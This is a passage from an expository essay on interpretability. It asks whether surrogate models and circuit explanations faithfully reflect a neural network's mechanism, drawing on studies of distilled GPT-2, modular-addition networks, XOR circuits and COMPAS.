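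*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes a position in the picture and returns a colour, so a single picture shows its output for every input. In one network, the internal values reflect the skull's symmetry. Networks trained on the same skull by the conventional method usually end up with two uncorrelated pathways for its two sides. Changing the weights and redrawing the picture makes this difference visible.

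### What a faithful explanation has to match

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They warn that when a judge relies on an explanation of a reoffending score, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

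Researchers have no agreed way to compare two reasoning processes, so Jacovi and Goldberg collected the assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. The most important one for surrogates is the "Model Assumption", which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They report that the field relies on this assumption, and leave the question of whether it is true to later work.

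The assumption combines a true claim with a false one. Models with the same reasoning do make the same predictions, at least if they have no randomness, so a surrogate can't be reasoning as the black box does on an input where their answers differ. The false claim is that models with the same predictions have the same reasoning, and the loop and the formula are a counterexample. Fidelity would measure faithfulness if that claim were true, since a perfect copy would then reason exactly as the original does. As it is, even a perfect fidelity score doesn't prove that a surrogate is faithful.

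Jacovi and Goldberg also derive a test for explanation methods: a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. This test turns premise 4 into a requirement, and it depends on the false claim. They cite experiments by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained networks to match another network's predictions but receive different explanations. Under the test, this result counts against the explanation method, but both explanations could be correct if the networks reason differently. A method that reported mechanisms would violate premise 4, because it would have to describe the loop and the formula differently.

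Feature attributions have a similar limit. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that two models can give similar weight to each input and still use different operations to process them. Similar attributions are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a shared reasoning process.

Some researchers define faithfulness without mentioning reasoning. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. A good surrogate can do this. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) objects that such tests look only at outputs, so they measure whether a model is consistent with itself.

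Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate values also match the model's at each layer. They relate this distinction to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs it. The loop and the formula solve the same problem with different algorithms. Using two terms seems better, because people can then say that a surrogate has one kind of faithfulness without claiming that it has the other.

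Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to be unachievable, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness, for particular tasks or regions of the input space. Measuring degrees of explanatory faithfulness requires a way to measure how similar two mechanisms are.

### What a student network keeps of its teacher

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, developed such a measure for distilled networks, which are small "students" trained to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Their main teacher was GPT-2, an early language model with 12 layers, and its student was DistilGPT2, which has six. The main task was to continue a series of numerals scattered among other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2".

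They measured performance by the margin

log( probability of the right number / probability of a wrong one )

Haskins and Adams disabled components one at a time, replacing each one's output with an average taken from corrupted prompts. They counted a component as important if disabling it cut the margin by at least 20%. Many of the important components were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Haskins and Adams then worked out what each important head did and looked for its counterpart in the other network.

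| Role of the attention head | Change in teacher's margin without it | Change in student's margin without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting similar items | −28% | No counterpart found |
| Detecting numerals | −33% | −88% |
| Moving numerals to the last position | −42% | −73% |
| Finding the next number | −35% | −78% |

The student relied much more on each head than the teacher did, partly because it had half as many. It also combined the functions of two of the teacher's processing blocks in one, and it had no counterpart to a block that pushed the teacher's answer towards the last number given instead of the next one. Someone who studied only the student would expect GPT-2 to lose most of its ability without its numeral-detecting head, but GPT-2 keeps two-thirds of its margin.

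The measure of similarity pairs each of the teacher's components with the most similar one in the student and computes

alignment = average of S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

where S is the similarity of the pair's internal activity. I_T and I_S are the two components' influence on the task, scaled so that the most influential component in each network scores 1. A pair with a similarity of 0.8 and influences of 1 and 0.5 contributes 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

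| Teacher and student | Task | Gap between their margins | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B and Minitron 4B | Numerals | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | Numerals | 2.20 | 0.95 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | Numerals | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 | Number words | 5.53 | 0.94 |
| BERT and DistilBERT | Number words | 0.66 | 0.84 |

On both tasks, the BERT pair performed more alike than the GPT-2 pair but had lower alignment. Haskins and Adams conclude that similar performance is not a reliable sign of similar internal computation.

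The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The gap compares average margins, so a small gap doesn't mean that two networks give the same answer to each prompt. BERT and DistilBERT were both poor at these tasks, so the gap between them could hardly have been large. Even on numerals, DistilGPT2 was an imperfect copy. It made the right number about 40 times as likely as the wrong one, compared with about 450 times for GPT-2. On another task, working out who receives something in a sentence, GPT-2's margin was 3.26 and DistilGPT2's was −0.29, which means that on average DistilGPT2 scored the wrong name higher.

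So none of these pairs had the same outputs but different mechanisms. But the study does show that training on a teacher's outputs doesn't by itself give a student the teacher's internal organisation. The alignment scores are hard to interpret, because GPT-2 and DistilBERT scored 0.77 even though they are not teacher and student.

Networks that learn the same exact task are a closer parallel to the two programs. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier work had found networks that place the numbers around a circle and add their angles, an algorithm called "Clock". Networks with a similar structure often learned a qualitatively different algorithm, called "Pizza", and small changes in a network's width or use of attention could change which one it learned.

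Whether Clock and Pizza networks count as different mechanisms depends on how closely we look. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, though they differ in detail. Anyone asking for "the mechanism" therefore needs to specify a level of description, just as anyone building a local surrogate needs to specify the neighbourhood it covers.

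### Many mechanisms in one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing inside a black box is enough to tell how it works, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

They first searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that can perform the task alone. They ran every possible part on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the units' actual values. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

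In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm and looked for units that carried out its steps. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". To test whether a unit holds the "both" step of the first version, we can run the network on the inputs 1 and 0, copy the unit's value, and paste it into a run on 1 and 1. In the algorithm, this swap changes "both" from true to false and the answer from 0 to 1. If the unit holds that step, the network's answer should change in the same way. They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

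As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

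Every weight in these networks is known, but it is uncertain which shorter description of their arithmetic deserves to be called the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a single ideal internal explanation. The XOR results don't refute this, but they show that the standard tests can't identify it. Méloux and colleagues accept that having several explanations may be harmless if people only want to predict or control the network.

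These are toy networks, and the evidence from language models is mixed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to one behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

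Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models. Every circuit was for copying a word that had followed the same words earlier in the text, and only how common the words were varied. The circuits had different connections, but a circuit found with one group of words generally worked on the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by the circuits from most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

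To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished them. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, circuits found through different but defensible analysis choices were not interchangeable. A difference between two circuit diagrams is therefore weak evidence of two mechanisms until someone tests whether one circuit can replace the other.

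### Explanations as answers to chosen questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a common framework for explanations based on a model's outputs and those based on its internals. Its title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain activity that seemed to track human emotions. They had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction.

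Methods for looking inside a network can fail in a similar way. The paper describes simple classifiers trained to predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's internal values. They did better than random guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Information can therefore be present inside a network that has learned nothing.

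The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate, including a circuit diagram drawn by someone with full access. The surrogate's job is to answer questions about the original system, and an explanatory task has three parts:

- a set of questions, with a distribution μ that sets how much each one counts
- a set of admissible explanations, such as linear formulas or circuits
- an error measure D, which compares an explanation's answer with the true one

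The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q, drawn from μ, of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)

and the best explanation is the one with the smallest error. If only one explanation achieves that minimum, apart from differences that people have agreed to ignore, the task is "identifiable". LIME fits this scheme, with questions about altered copies of a case, short linear formulas as explanations and a weighted squared error. The new element is that questions may also concern the system's internals, such as what the output would be if we forced a unit to take a certain value.

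A small example in the paper shows why the choice of questions matters. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X. The candidate explanations differ in which units they include, and they fix the rest at 0.

| Explanation | Correct on ordinary inputs? | Output for X = 0 if we set A to 1 | Output for X = 0 if we set B to 1 |
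|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | Only when X = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B only | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The actual system | – | 1 | 1 |

Questions about outputs can't distinguish between three explanations: "A only", "B only" and "both A and B". Preferring the simplest one doesn't help, because "A only" and "B only" are equally simple, and swapping the two units leaves the system unchanged. Forcing each unit to 1 rules out every explanation except the one with both units. If at least one explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can reduce the number that do but can't increase it.

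The framework doesn't determine which questions to ask, so people can choose a set that favours the explanation they prefer. The paper proposes that they report their choice. The framework is also compatible with the idea that a network has one true algorithm, but anyone who claims to have found that algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

### Which questions a copy can answer

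People who defend surrogates usually want to know what the black box would do with a different input, such as whether a lender would approve an applicant who had more savings. They can learn this from any copy that gives the same output as the black box for the changed input, however the copy works, and they can use a perfect copy to answer every question of this kind.

Critics who ask for the mechanism want to know what would happen if something inside the black box changed, for instance if one of GPT-2's attention heads failed. The copy may have no such head. If it has a similar one, disabling it shows how the copy responds, but the original may respond differently. Comparing more outputs can't rule this out, because two models can agree on every output and still respond differently to a change inside them.

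*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a parallel argument about science. Suppose a researcher has a model that predicts a phenomenon perfectly and a correct explanation of that model. Her evidence would be the same whether or not the model shared the phenomenon's structure. If she believes that it does and is right, her belief is true by luck and isn't knowledge.

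Some disputes are about a model's outputs even though they seem to be about its mechanism. For most purposes, asking whether COMPAS uses race means asking whether the score would change if a defendant's race changed and every other input stayed the same. The company that owns COMPAS could find out by running the program. Outsiders could not answer the question because they lacked inputs, not because they could not see the program's steps. But a program that added 5 points for race and later subtracted them would pass this test, and someone would have to read its code to find out that it had used race.

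Showing that two models take the same internal steps requires evidence beyond matching outputs. The most direct evidence comes from experiments on the original model's components. Another source is a copy trained to match those components, as in *Circuit Distillation* (2025), where a student learns to reproduce selected circuits of its teacher. The method is meant to transfer abilities, and the paper doesn't claim to prove that the two networks are equivalent. Training can also make a copy store information in a chosen place, as with Causal Proxy Models, but this doesn't show where the black box stores it.

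Circuit distillation and experiments on components both require access to the original model's internals. An outsider may have only the owner's description of how the model was built, which the model's outputs can refute but not confirm. Rudin and colleagues, for example, could show that the effect of age on COMPAS scores didn't fit Northpointe's published formula.
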